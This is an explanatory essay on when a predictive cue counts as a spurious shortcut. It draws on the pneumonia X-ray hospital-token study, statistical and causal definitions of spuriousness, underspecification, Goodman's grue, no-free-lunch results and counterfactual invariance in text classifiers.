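# When a cue counts as a shortcut and when it counts as evidence

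## What a cue is and what "spurious" can mean

A machine learning model that classifies inputs can reach the right answer in more than one way. Given a photograph of a cow, it may respond to the shape of the animal or to the grass under its feet, since most photographed cows stand on grass. Researchers call the link between grass and the answer "cow" a spurious correlation, and they say that a model relying on it takes a shortcut. Both terms imply that the model should have used something else. People who agree with that judgment often give different reasons for it, and there is disagreement about whether the judgment applies to some cues, such as negation words, the length of an answer option and the most common answer to a type of question.

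### The hospital in the X-ray

In a much-cited example from radiology, *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained neural networks to detect pneumonia using 158,323 chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health Clinical Center (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a patient care network in Indiana. The records showed pneumonia in 34.2% of scans at Mount Sinai, 1.2% at NIH and 1.0% in Indiana, so anyone who knew only where a scan came from could make a decent guess at the diagnosis.

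A model's AUC is the chance that it scores a randomly chosen scan with pneumonia above a randomly chosen scan without it (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect). Ranking the pooled Mount Sinai and NIH scans by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861. A network trained on scans from both hospitals reached 0.931 on new scans from the same two places and 0.815 on scans from Indiana. It reached only 0.805 when tested on Mount Sinai scans alone and 0.733 on NIH scans alone. The network therefore probably got much of its 0.931 by telling the hospitals apart.

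Technicians place a metal token on the patient to mark left and right, and this token often looked different from site to site. Zech and colleagues trained a separate network to identify the hospital, which it did correctly for more than 99.9% of NIH and Mount Sinai scans, and heatmaps of that network highlighted the token. They wrote only that models "can leverage" such features to predict disease, but retellings commonly say that the pneumonia network relied on the token, as *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) does. The token wasn't even necessary for identifying the hospital. In a sample of 100 NIH scans, an average of about 36 of the 49 regions of an image were each enough to identify it with at least 95% certainty.

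A further experiment shows that the pneumonia networks used the hospital a scan came from to predict pneumonia, whatever marks they used to identify it. The team drew sets of 20,000 patients, half from Mount Sinai and half from NIH, and kept the overall pneumonia rate at 5% while changing how the cases were split between the two. When the hospitals had equal rates, a network scored 0.739 on new scans from the same hospitals and 0.732 on scans from Indiana. When the rates were 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, the score rose to 0.899 on new scans from the same hospitals and fell to 0.641 on the Indiana scans. The Indiana data contain only 39 positive scans, so the scores there are rough, but a gap that large is hard to explain by noise.

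Bell and Wang (2026), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, list four faults one could find in such a model: the token is not relevant to the task, a rule based on it will fail on scans from other hospitals, a physician would not diagnose pneumonia that way, and a wrong diagnosis could harm patients.

All four complaints apply to the token, but only some apply to certain other cues, so whether those cues are spurious depends on which complaint we mean. Zech and colleagues mention chest tubes, which doctors insert to treat a pneumothorax (air trapped around the lung). A network that detects the tube could do well in many hospitals, because treatment is similar in all of them, and still miss the untreated patient in the emergency department, who is the one who needs a diagnosis. Bell and Wang give a social example. Posts that mention certain minority groups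 are more likely to contain abuse, because those groups attract so much of it, and the pattern is stable. But a toxicity filter that uses the pattern will also flag harmless posts in which people describe themselves as gay or lesbian. The objection here is that the filter does harm, even though the correlation is real.

### Cues, labels and shortcuts

A *cue*, or feature, is any property of an input that a model could use to predict the label, such as a word, a length, a patch of grass, or a token. The *label* is the answer that a dataset records as correct, but it may not be true. For example, Mount Sinai used software to label scans from the radiologists' reports, and it marked a scan positive even if the radiologist had only mentioned pneumonia as a possibility, a looser standard than at the other two sites. A model learns its decision rule from the examples in the *training set*, and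 developers check the rule on a separate set of examples, the *test set*. A *benchmark* is a shared dataset with a scoring method that developers use to compare models.

Developers usually make the training and test sets by splitting one collection at random. Statisticians call such a test set i.i.d. (independent and identically distributed) with respect to the training data. Testing on it exposes a model that has merely memorized its training examples, but not one that uses a quirk of the whole collection, because the quirk is present in both sets.

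Some quirks are *annotation artifacts*, links between cue and label that come from the way people wrote or labeled the dataset. If the writers of contradictory sentences tend to use the word "not", then "not" will predict "contradiction" in that dataset, whether or not it does in ordinary prose. The hospital cue was partly an artifact, because Mount Sinai's loose labeling raised its pneumonia rate. But it also reflected a real difference between the patients. Most of Mount Sinai's scans came from portable machines at the bedsides of inpatients too unstable to travel to the radiology department, while the Indiana scans all came from outpatients.

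The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) uses two terms for these origins. A *world-induced* correlation exists outside the dataset, such as waterbirds spending more time near water than landbirds. A *sampling-induced* correlation exists only because of how someone collected the data, as when every waterbird photograph happens to carry a photographer's signature. Under the survey's definition, either kind is spurious if it links the label to a feature that isn't relevant to solving the task in the intended way. A shortcut arises when a model bases its decisions on a spurious correlation. Which correlations are spurious therefore depends on the task. If the aim were to classify birds by habitat, the background would be relevant and the bird's own features would be the spurious cue.

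*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) supplied the definition of a shortcut that much of the field cites. The definition starts with all possible decision rules, most of which are useless, and narrows them to those that solve the training data, then to those that also solve an i.i.d. test set, which excludes rules that merely overfit. The remaining rules all score well on a standard benchmark, but they can still differ on *out-of-distribution* data, meaning data that differ systematically from the training set. A shortcut is a rule that passes the i.i.d. test but fails on out-of-distribution data. Geirhos and colleagues call the rule that passes both the "intended solution".

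In a toy example from Geirhos and colleagues, a small network was trained to tell stars from moons. In the training images, stars always appear at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network could classify these images correctly by at least three rules, using shape, position, or the number of white pixels, since the moons are smaller. It learned position, and its accuracy fell to chance when the researchers moved the shapes around. Nothing in the training images favored shape. People expect the network to use shape because they classify such pictures that way themselves, and the researchers concede that the choice of intended rule is "clearly in the eye of the beholder".

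The definition therefore has two parts, failure on different data and departure from what someone intended. They occur together in the toy example but may not with the chest tube. Testing on patients who have not yet been treated would expose the chest tube rule, but testing at another hospital might not.

### The older meaning in statistics

Karl Pearson introduced the word "spurious" to statistics in 1897, at first for a narrow problem with ratios. As *Depicting deterministic variables within directed acyclic graphs* recounts, he warned that two ratios with the same denominator will correlate even if their numerators are unrelated. Let *x*, *y* and *z* be unrelated quantities, and let *a*, *b* and *c* be their small proportional deviations from their averages. Then *x/z* deviates proportionally from its typical value by about *a* − *c*, and *y/z* by about *b* − *c*. The ratios correlate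 because both deviations include *c*. If *a*, *b* and *c* all have the same variance *v*, the ratios' deviations have covariance *v* and variance 2*v* each, so their correlation is about one half.

Pearson's own illustration, retold in *Noise leads to the perceived increase in evolutionary rates*, is of a biologist who wants to confirm that each femur in a set of bones is matched with the right tibia. The biologist divides the femur and tibia lengths by the length of the humerus and expects the two ratios to be highly correlated if the bones are grouped correctly. The correlation is high even though an imp has shuffled the bones between specimens.

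The word "spurious" soon covered more than ratios. The lecture slide *Pearson's Shock* quotes a passage that uses it for the correlation that appears when unlike groups are pooled, even though none of the groups shows one on its own. This can happen in a dataset from two hospitals. If each hospital marks all its scans with its own token, the token can't separate sick patients from healthy ones within either hospital. But it can predict pneumonia well across both if the disease is much more common at one of them.

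In 1954 the economist Herbert Simon connected the term "spurious" to causation. Researchers usually checked a correlation by adding a third variable and seeing whether the correlation persisted or vanished, and Simon argued that interpreting the result requires an exact definition of causal order among the variables. Statisticians now generally follow this approach and call a correlation spurious if neither variable causes the other and the link comes from chance or a common cause. *A causation coefficient and taxonomy of correlation/causation relationships* (2017) distinguishes these two sources and uses "coincidental correlation" only for a fluke of a finite sample. In its example of a common cause, shortsightedness in children correlates with sleeping in a lit room because shortsighted parents are more likely both to have shortsighted children and to put in night lights.

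A correlation that is spurious in this sense can still be useful for prediction. Bell and Wang give the example of the tides and the brightness of the night, which both depend on the phase of the moon. Altering the tide would not brighten the sky, so the correlation is spurious, but nighttime brightness might predict the tides reasonably well. Statisticians call a correlation spurious to warn against interpreting it causally. In machine learning, the objection is usually to a classifier using the correlation, which it can do without anyone interpreting it causally.

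The old statistical definition is hard to apply to machine learning. Ye and colleagues begin with it, describing a correlation due to coincidence or an outside variable, but their formal definition requires an attribute to be "non-predictive" of the label and to occur with more than one label in the training data, so a model using it errs on some examples. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* objects that a spurious correlation can be perfect. If the signature appeared on every waterbird photograph and no others, it would be the wrong cue to use even though it predicted every label in that dataset correctly.

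### What researchers appeal to in print

Bell and Wang wanted to learn which meaning researchers use. They searched the Semantic Scholar index for "spurious correlation", "spurious feature" and "shortcut", and found 713 papers in machine learning, language processing and computer vision that had at least one citation and a free PDF. From a random 200 they discarded low-quality preprints and irrelevant papers, such as those about "shortcut connections" in neural networks. This left 49, to which they added 16 that those papers cited often. They each coded the 65 papers independently, then compared their readings and agreed on a list of categories. With a research assistant, they applied the list to the other 513 papers, of which 222 were relevant, bringing the total to 287.

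| Ground for calling a correlation spurious | What a model should use instead | Papers | Share of 287 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generalizability | Correlations that hold on unseen data | 126 | 44% |
| Relevance | Correlations relevant to the task | 104 | 36% |
| Harmfulness | Correlations that do no social or ethical harm | 80 | 28% |
| Human-likeness | Correlations a person would use for the same task | 53 | 18% |
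| Causality | Correlations that reflect cause and effect | 12 | 4% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because a paper could fall into several categories. They don't measure support for rival definitions, because many papers never define the term, and Bell and Wang often inferred the category from the reason an author gave for wanting a solution. A sentence in an introduction about models failing in the real world is enough to suggest generalizability, and such sentences are easy to write. Because of the search terms, a paper that used only the terms "annotation artifacts" or "dataset bias" could enter the sample only through a bibliography. Bell and Wang also coded published texts rather than watching researchers at work, so the figures describe how people justify the word in print, which may differ from how they decide in practice that a cue is bad.

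Even with those allowances, the definition in the bottom row, which comes from statistics textbooks, is the one machine learning papers invoke least. Bell and Wang conclude that spuriousness in this literature is usually a relation between the data and someone's expectations rather than a property of the data alone.

Researchers have tried to state those expectations exactly. On the causal view, a cue is spurious if it does not cause the label. On the generalization view, it is spurious if its link to the label does not hold in other data that matter. On the compositional view, which comes from work on language, any correlation between a single word and the label is spurious, because meaning depends on how words combine. On the construct view, borrowed from educational testing, a cue is spurious if it is not part of the ability the test is meant to measure. On the human-based view, a cue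 is spurious if people do not use it when they do the same task.

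## Why labeled data cannot say which feature a task intends

Each of these views adds something to the data, such as a claim about causes, other datasets or people. Some addition is necessary because the labels often fit several rules equally well, and collecting more labels may not help.

### Two rules that fit the same examples

Suppose a developer wants a classifier that separates computer code from prose. All the code in the training set happens to be in Spanish and all the prose in English. The developer labels the code X and the prose Y.

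| | Spanish | English |
|---|---|---|
| **Code** | X | no examples |
| **Prose** | no examples | Y |

The rule "X if the passage is code" gets every training example right, and so does "X if the passage is in Spanish". The two rules give different answers only for passages in the two empty cells. If the developer collects a million more passages in the same way, all of them will fall in the filled cells, and both rules will still be perfect. A randomly split test set has the same empty cells, so it can't distinguish the rules either.

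Bayes' rule gives the same answer. Data change the odds between two hypotheses only if one of them makes the data more probable than the other does. Here both rules predict every label with certainty, so

P(code rule | data) / P(language rule | data) = P(code rule) / P(language rule).

The data don't change the odds between the two rules. If we favor the code rule, our reason came from somewhere else, probably from knowing what the developer wanted. There are also more than two candidates, since Bell and Wang note that infinitely many functions fit a fixed training set perfectly.

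One passage of English code labeled X would rule out the language rule. But the developer first has to notice that the data has no such passage, and a developer who wanted a language detector would label the same passage Y. Other rules would still fit the data, such as "X if the passage is Spanish or code or both", which differs from the code rule only on Spanish prose.

In 2026 a researcher tried this case on Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, by fine-tuning it (training it further on new examples) to sort Spanish code from English prose. The prompt mentioned only "two categories, X or Y". When given English code and Spanish prose, the model sorted by language.

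The researcher then repeated the test with 37 two-valued features, including capital letters, frequent negation, a medical topic and lying. Another language model wrote most of the passages, and a third checked them. The features formed 663 usable pairs, and the researcher trained on each pair in both possible combinations. The researcher scored each run by the average log-odds by which the model favored one feature over the other in the two cells it had not seen.

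A single number per feature, much like a chess rating, predicted most of these outcomes. When the researcher left a pair out and computed the ratings from the rest, the higher-rated feature won that pair 92.4% of the time. Language and leetspeak (replacing letters with digits) were among the strongest features, while lying, harmful advice and flattery of the user were among the weakest. A few results depended on which values of the two features appeared together. A model learned mood when trained to separate confident, happy passages from hedged, sad ones, but learned confidence when trained to separate confident, sad passages from hedged, happy ones.

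When a third cell was filled with labels that followed the weaker feature, the model labeled the fourth cell correctly in only 69% of cases. It could still make errors there because an "either or both" rule also fits the three filled cells. The researcher used AI tools for much of the work and thinks at least one conclusion is probably wrong, but gives the overall story about an 80% chance of being right.

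### Goodman's grue

The philosopher Nelson Goodman raised the same difficulty for all inference from experience in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955). Suppose that every emerald examined before a certain time *t* was green. We take this as support for the claim that all emeralds are green. Goodman defined a thing as "grue" if it is examined before *t* and is green, or is not examined before *t* and is blue. Every emerald examined before *t* is therefore also grue. If that supports the claim that all emeralds are grue, we should expect emeralds first examined after *t* to be blue. No emerald has to change color for all emeralds to be grue, since the two claims differ only about emeralds that nobody examined before *t*.

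Goodman argued that we can't dismiss "grue" just because its definition mentions a time, since which definitions mention a time depends on which words we start with. Let "bleen" mean blue if examined before *t* and green otherwise. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define "green" as "grue if examined before *t*, and bleen otherwise", so for that speaker the definition of "green" mentions a time.

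David Hume explained predictions from past experience by habit, saying that we come to expect regularities we have met repeatedly. Goodman objected that only some regularities have this effect. For example, until a lecture's final sentence, everything the audience has heard from the speaker came before that sentence, but nobody concludes that everything they will ever hear from the speaker will come before it.

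Goodman answered that "green" is better *entrenched* than "grue", meaning that people have used it in many past predictions. The emeralds fit both words, so the choice rests on the history of a language. In the code example, entrenchment would exclude strange rules such as "X if the passage is code written before 2027 or prose written later", but it would not decide between "code" and "Spanish", because both words have a long history of use.

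### No free lunch

In the 1990s David Wolpert and others proved the no-free-lunch theorems, which show that all learning algorithms have the same expected accuracy on unseen inputs if every way of labeling those inputs is equally likely. For example, the two empty cells in the table above can be labeled XX, XY, YX or YY. Whatever a learner predicts, it gets both right in one of these cases, one right in two and neither right in the last, so its accuracy averages 50%.

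*What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) applies this to cross-validation, the common scientific practice of repeatedly holding back part of the data and choosing the learning algorithm that predicts it best. Averaged over all labelings, a scientist who instead chooses the algorithm that predicts the held-back data worst does just as well on new inputs. Preferring cross-validation therefore amounts to assuming that some labelings are more probable than others.

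Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2022) argue in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* that learning algorithms can be justified despite the theorems. They accept that a procedure which uses only data must have some built-in bias. But many standard algorithms also take a *model* as input, meaning a set of candidate rules that the user chooses, and there are mathematical guarantees on how close the algorithm will come to the best rule in that set. These guarantees justify using the algorithm, but they don't help with the code example. If the set contains both the code rule and the language rule, they tie for best on the training distribution, and the guarantee holds whichever one the algorithm picks.

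In *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, Lattimore and Hutter (2011) argue that a general bias toward simple rules lets an algorithm succeed on all structured problems. Almost all possible labelings of a large set of inputs have no pattern, so treating all labelings as equally likely means expecting mostly noise. This is a good answer to general skepticism about learning, but it gives no reason to think that the simpler of two structured rules is the one a developer wanted, and "is it code?" and "is it Spanish?" are both simple.

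### Equal scores and different behavior

Researchers can't list all the rules that fit a large dataset, but they can train the same network several times and compare the results. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure *underspecified* if it can return many different models that score about equally well on held-out data from the training distribution.

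One model of an epidemic has two unknowns, the transmission rate *β* and the average duration of infection *D*. Cases initially grow at the rate *β* − 1/*D*, so only that difference can be estimated from early case counts, not *β* or *D* separately. Two pairs of values that fit the early cases equally well predicted peaks that were orders of magnitude apart.

The team then trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, that differed only in their random seed. Their accuracy averaged 75.9% on ordinary test photographs, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points, and 19.7% on heavily pixelated versions, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on the ordinary photographs was a poor predictor of its accuracy on the pixelated ones.

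The team's test of BERT, a language model, is more relevant to shortcuts, since a model can have trouble with pixelated images without using one. They pretrained BERT five times and fine-tuned each version 20 times to rate how similar two sentences are. All 100 resulting models did well, with ratings that correlated with human ratings at 0.87 to 0.90. The team then measured whether each model rated "a doctor is walking" as more similar to "a man is walking" or to "a woman is walking", and by how much, and did the same for other professions. The correlation between this difference and the real share of women in each profession ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 across the models. Some models had therefore learned to rely on gender much more than others, and this was almost impossible to tell from the ordinary test scores.

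D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from cases in which the cue improves the score. They mention a skin cancer classifier that relied on the ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. The marks may carry information that the rest of the photograph lacks, so a model that didn't use them could score worse on held-out data. In an underspecified case, a model without the shortcut can score just as well, and arbitrary details of training determine which model the developer gets.

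### Features that disagree

The two features in the code example always agree, but data in which they sometimes disagree may not reveal the right one either. *ZIN* (Lin, Tan and colleagues, 2022) proves that this can happen even with unlimited data. The paper assumes that a causal process generates the data, and it calls a feature *invariant* if the feature directly causes the label. The data come from several environments, such as different hospitals or years, and the link between a spurious feature and the label may vary across them. The learner gets the pooled data, with no record of which environment each example came from.

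Their example has two features, *X*₁ and *X*₂, and a label *Y*, each either 0 or 1. In the first process, *X*₁ is a coin flip and *Y* copies it 75% of the time. *X*₂ then copies *Y* 80% of the time in one environment and 90% in the other, so *X*₁ is the invariant feature. In the second process, *X*₂ is the coin flip and *Y* copies it 85% of the time. *X*₁ then copies *Y* 80% of the time in one environment and 70% in the other, which makes *X*₂ the invariant feature. With equal amounts of data from the two environments, both processes produce the same proportions:

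| | *X*₂ matches *Y* | *X*₂ differs from *Y* |
|---|---|---|
| ***X*₁ matches *Y*** | 63.75% | 11.25% |
| ***X*₁ differs from *Y*** | 21.25% | 3.75% |

The features disagree in 32.5% of the examples, but the pooled data are equally consistent with either one being the cause. The theorem shows that for any pooled distribution of the kind it covers, another process generates the same data but has different invariant features, at least one of which was spurious in the original process.

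Lin and colleagues also tested several methods on images of colored digits. The digit's shape determined the label (with some noise) in one dataset, and its color did in the other. The test images reversed the spurious link. EIIL, a method for inferring environments from pooled data, scored 67.2% when shape was the cause and 17.8% when color was. Ordinary training did poorly in the opposite case, scoring 14.5% when shape was the cause and 80.1% when color was. A method given each image's environment scored 66.4% and 84.7%. Less direct information, such as the time or place of each observation, can also be enough under conditions that the paper derives.

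The theorem is about finding causes, which may not be the features a developer wants a model to use. With knowledge of the environments, we can tell that one feature has a stable link to the label, but the developer may have intended the other.

### What breaks the tie

A learning algorithm has to return some rule even when the data don't determine one. Neural networks tend to favor features that are easy to learn. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) proves this for a small network. Each input is a list of *d* numbers, each +1 or −1. The correct label is +1 if the first two numbers differ and −1 if they match, a function called exclusive-or (XOR). Neither number predicts the label by itself, so the network has to learn the combination. The third number equals the label except in a small fraction *λ* of the examples.

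The network learns by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the error on a batch of examples. Since the third number predicts the label by itself, the weights on it grow exponentially from early on. Soon the network classifies most examples correctly by a wide margin, so they cause little further adjustment and the XOR part stays small. LaBonte and Muthukumar stop training at about the point where the network would have learned XOR if the third number had carried no information. The network's accuracy is then close to 100% on inputs where the third number matches the label and close to 0% where it doesn't.

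The proof assumes that the exceptions become vanishingly rare as *d* grows, with *λ* much smaller than 1/log *d*. If their share stays constant, preliminary evidence suggests that the network eventually learns XOR but also keeps the shortcut.

Researchers have not agreed on how to measure a feature's simplicity. Bombari and Mondelli (2025), in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, list several measures, including the size of the smallest network that can learn the feature. They study linear regression, and measure a model's reliance on the background by swapping the object in front of it. If a truck replaces a boat and the model's output still varies with the original label, the model must be using the blue background.

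With enough data and no penalty on large weights, the regression does not learn to rely on the background, on average. Developers often add a penalty because it reduces error on new data. Bombari and Mondelli prove that the penalty with the lowest error on ordinary test data lies in a range where reliance on the background is positive and increases with the penalty. A developer who tunes the penalty for the best test score will therefore get a model that relies somewhat on the background.

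### Pretraining and written instructions

These proofs concern regressions and small networks that start with random weights. Developers now usually start with a model pretrained on a vast amount of human writing, and they can tell it what they want. One could reply that pretraining, or a written description of the task, supplies the intention that the labels leave out.

Pretraining helps break ties, and it seems to break them similarly in different models. In the experiment with 37 features, fine-tuning four other pretrained models gave similar rankings, with rank correlations of 0.82 to 0.92. But a default ranking can't match every developer's intention. With a neutral prompt, someone who wanted a code detector and someone who wanted a language detector would both get a language detector from the same Spanish code and English prose.

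Those two developers could at least write different descriptions of the task. When the researcher named one of the features in the prompt, the fine-tuned model shifted toward that feature in the large majority of cases, usually even when it had previously favored a competing one. Naming a feature had little effect on a *probe*, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activations, when the probe averaged those activations over the whole passage.

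In *Focus on This, Not That! Steering LLMs with Adaptive Feature Specification*, Lamb, Davies and colleagues (2024) trained models to follow instructions to focus on one feature or ignore another, so the correct answer to the same input depended on the instruction. The models learned to do this even for features that had not come up in training. However, the synthetic training sets deliberately broke the correlation between the spurious feature and the label. They included the equivalent of all four cells in the code example, so the models did not have to learn from the instruction alone. Lamb and colleagues report that the method still works on more realistic data where this condition holds less strictly.

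Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report a stricter test in *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training*. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, a language model from Meta, on 200 arithmetic examples in which the first number was always two less than the answer and the second always two more. "Add 2 to the first number" and "subtract 2 from the second" both fit every example. For the inputs 17 and 5, however, the first rule gives 19 and the second gives 3. After ordinary fine-tuning, the model followed the first rule on 65.3% of test questions where the rules disagreed and the second on 34.7%.

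The team then added a sentence before each training example stating which number to use, and left it out of the test. After training with a sentence that favored the first rule, the model followed that rule 54.2% of the time, less often than with no sentence. Training with a sentence that favored the second rule raised the model's use of that rule to 51.6%. Including the sentence in the test questions as well raised the two figures to 76.0% and 81.1%.

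A different training method did much better. It rewarded the model for giving the right answer after a correct description of the task and penalized it for giving the same answer after a misleading one. The model then followed the intended rule on 96.3% to 100% of the test questions, which came with no description. A sentence describing the task can therefore determine which rule a model learns, if the writer knows the intended rule and the training method makes good use of the sentence.

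The gains were smaller on a real language task, deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Gao and colleagues fine-tuned on 1,000 examples and tested on pairs where the second sentence reuses words from the first but doesn't follow from it. The description included a warning against treating reused words as a sign that the second sentence follows. Llama's accuracy on these pairs was 39.2% with ordinary fine-tuning, 42.3% with the description in the training prompt and 47.5% with the new method. For Qwen 2.5 7B the figures were 45.1%, 43.4% and 50.3%. Even with the new method, both models got about half of the pairs wrong.

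## The view that spurious means not causing the label

On the causal view, we can choose between rules that fit the same data by asking whether changing only the cue would change the correct label. The cue is legitimate if it would and spurious if it would not. Swapping the metal token on a chest X-ray for another hospital's does not change the patient's lungs, so the token is spurious however well it predicts pneumonia.

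Under this criterion, a cue can be spurious even if it predicts every label, as the photographer's signature might on the waterbird photographs. The criterion also explains why a developer who changes an actor's name in a film review expects a sentiment classifier to give the same answer. Recent papers still define the term this way. *The Trap of Trajectory* (2026), on the memory of AI agents, calls an association spurious if it does not reflect a real causal relationship. *Probing the Probes* (2025) calls a feature spuriously correlated with a concept if it predicts the concept but is not causally necessary for it.

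### Intervention, confounding and selection

An *intervention* sets a variable to a chosen value, overriding whatever would normally determine it. Feder, Keith and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing*, imagine an online forum where users can display a male or female icon. The managers want to know whether the female icon causes a post to get fewer likes. They could intervene by flipping a coin to choose the icon for each post. Any systematic difference in likes would then come from the icon, because the coin flip is unrelated to the author or the content.

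Without the coin, the managers have to worry about *confounding*, in which a third variable influences both of the variables they are comparing. Suppose the male icon is the default, only experienced users change it, and their posts are more popular. Posts with the female icon could then get more likes on average even if readers ignored the icons. In the pneumonia data, the hospital was the confounder.

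*Selection* creates an association through how cases are chosen for a dataset. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, give the example of a collection that includes only films with at least 100 reviews. If most romantic comedies get that many but only excellent horror films do, horror will predict a high score in the collection, whether or not it does among films in general.

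### Counterfactual invariance

Veitch and colleagues wanted a formal version of the test in which a developer changes a name and checks the prediction. Let *X* be the input, *Y* the label, *f* the classifier, and *Z* a property that should not influence its predictions. Let *X*(*z*) be the input we would have seen if *Z* had been *z* and all else had stayed the same. The classifier is *counterfactually invariant* to *Z* if, with probability 1,

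*f*(*X*(*z*)) = *f*(*X*(*z*′)) for all values *z* and *z*′.

In one of their two main examples, *X* is the text of a product review, *Y* is the number of "helpful" votes it gets, and *Z* is its sentiment. Readers vote after reading, so the text causes the label, and predicting the votes from the text is *causal prediction*:

sentiment → text → votes

Veitch and colleagues divide the text into three parts according to these links. The first part does not depend on sentiment but may affect the votes, and it might include the choice of topic. The second may depend on sentiment but does not affect the votes. The third depends on sentiment and also affects the votes. For example, an enthusiastic reviewer may write a longer, more detailed review, which readers find more helpful. The division is only conceptual, and nobody has to identify which words belong to which part.

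Sentiment therefore affects the votes through the extra detail. But the two can also be associated through a confounder. If books tend to get more positive reviews than other products, and book buyers are more likely to mark reviews as helpful, then positive reviews will collect more votes even if sentiment makes no difference to any reader.

In the other example, *X* is a film review, *Y* is its star rating and *Z* is the film's genre. Here the reviewer writes the text to express an opinion, so the label causes the text, and so does the genre:

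rating → text ← genre

Predicting the rating from the text it influenced is *anti-causal prediction*. Genre and rating may be associated because fans of romantic comedies give higher ratings to all films than fans of horror do. A classifier can then learn to treat "Hugh Grant" as a sign of a good rating, because the name indicates the genre and the genre predicts the rating. Again, some parts of the text depend only on the genre, some only on the rating, and some on both. The phrase "laugh-out-loud funny" depends on both, since reviewers normally use it only to praise a comedy.

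Veitch and colleagues call the association between *Y* and *Z* *purely spurious* if, once we know *Z* and the part of the text that *Z* does not affect (*X*⊥), the rest of the text gives no further information about *Y*. In symbols, *Y* is independent of *X* given *X*⊥ and *Z*. The example of the enthusiastic reviewer violates this condition because the extra detail does give further information about the votes.

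A counterfactually invariant classifier must ignore that detail anyway, because it would be missing if the reviewer had been less enthusiastic. The formal requirement is stricter here than the simple causal view, which would count the detail as legitimate because it causes people to vote for the review. To prove that invariance can make predictions worse, the paper uses a feature that is present only when both the label and *Z* have a certain value, much like "laugh-out-loud funny". The phrase would be excellent evidence of a good rating in any collection of reviews, but an invariant classifier can't use it, because changing the genre would remove it. The team leaves the analyst to decide whether such a link is spurious, and calls this "a problem-specific judgement".

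### What invariance looks like in ordinary data

Nobody can observe the same review as it would have been for a film of another genre, so a developer can't check the definition directly. Veitch and colleagues instead derived statistical patterns that every invariant classifier must show, called signatures. The right signature depends on the causal structure:

| Causal structure | What must hold if *f* is invariant to *Z* |
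|---|---|
| The label causes the text | Predictions are independent of *Z* among inputs with the same label |
| The text causes the label; confounding but no selection | Predictions are independent of *Z* |
| The text causes the label; selection but no confounding; purely spurious association | Predictions are independent of *Z* among inputs with the same label |

An invented set of 1,000 film reviews illustrates the top row. Half the films are romantic comedies, whose reviewers are generous, and half are horror films, whose reviewers are harsh. One classifier uses only words of praise and blame, and it gets 75% of reviews right in each genre. The other predicts a good rating for every romantic comedy and a bad rating for every horror film.

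| Genre | True rating | Reviews | "Good" predictions from opinion words | "Good" predictions from genre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Romantic comedy | Good | 400 | 300 (75%) | 400 (100%) |
| Horror | Good | 100 | 75 (75%) | 0 (0%) |
| Romantic comedy | Bad | 100 | 25 (25%) | 100 (100%) |
| Horror | Bad | 400 | 100 (25%) | 0 (0%) |

The genre classifier is right about 800 reviews and the opinion classifier about 750, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would choose the genre classifier. But the opinion classifier has the right signature, because it predicts "good" equally often for both genres among good reviews, and also among bad reviews. Its predictions still depend on genre overall, since it predicts "good" for 65% of romantic comedies and 35% of horror films. They should, because even a perfect classifier would predict "good" for 80% of the romantic comedies and 20% of the horror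 films, the true proportions of good reviews. If a developer mistook the causal structure and required overall independence, the classifier could meet that requirement only by making errors.

Suppose the classifiers are then used on a website where the horror fans are the generous ones and the proportions are reversed. The genre classifier's accuracy falls to 20%, while the opinion classifier's stays at 75%. Veitch and colleagues prove a general result of this kind for new data in which only the confounding or selection changes, while the causal graph and the overall share of each label stay the same. Under certain conditions, the invariant classifier with the lowest error on the training data also has the lowest error of any invariant classifier on the new data.

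A classifier can have the right signature without being invariant, because the signature describes proportions in groups of reviews, while invariance is a condition on each review. For example, a classifier could predict "good" for romantic comedies and "bad" for horror films when the review has an odd number of words, and do the opposite when the number is even. If half the reviews in each row of the table have an odd number of words, it predicts "good" for half of every row, so its predictions are independent of genre. But changing the genre of any review without changing the number of words would flip the prediction.

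Fawkes and Evans (2023) prove in *Results on Counterfactual Invariance* that no set of independence conditions guarantees that even a small share of predictions would stay the same if *Z* changed. They also prove that, in almost all causal models with discrete variables, the only invariant classifiers are those that use nothing *Z* affects. If *Z* affects every variable, the only invariant classifier is one that always gives the same answer. This is a serious problem if genre influences nearly everything a reviewer writes.

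### Experiments with reviews

Since the signature guarantees so little, the benefit of enforcing it has to be tested in practice. Veitch and colleagues fine-tuned BERT with a penalty for departing from a signature. The *marginal* penalty measured how predictions differed across values of *Z* in all the data, and the *conditional* penalty measured this separately for each label.

In the first test, the team added a suffix to very common words in Amazon clothing reviews, turning "the" into "thexxxxx" or "theyyyyy". They then sampled the reviews so that the suffix predicted the star rating. They could produce true counterfactuals by swapping the suffixes. Since a reviewer writes the text to explain the rating, the data are anti-causal and the conditional penalty is the right one. With that penalty, swapping the suffixes changed as few as 1.4% of the predicted labels, compared with 2.8% at best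 for the marginal penalty. Strong marginal penalties also reduced accuracy.

The second test used sentiment as *Z*, with the star rating as a proxy. One set of models predicted whether readers found a review helpful, which is causal prediction. Another predicted whether the product had a "Clothing" tag, which is anti-causal because the kind of product affects the text. The team then swapped positive and negative adjectives in the reviews. In both cases, the penalty that matched the causal structure made the predictions less sensitive to the swap. The marginal penalty made the anti-causal models more sensitive.

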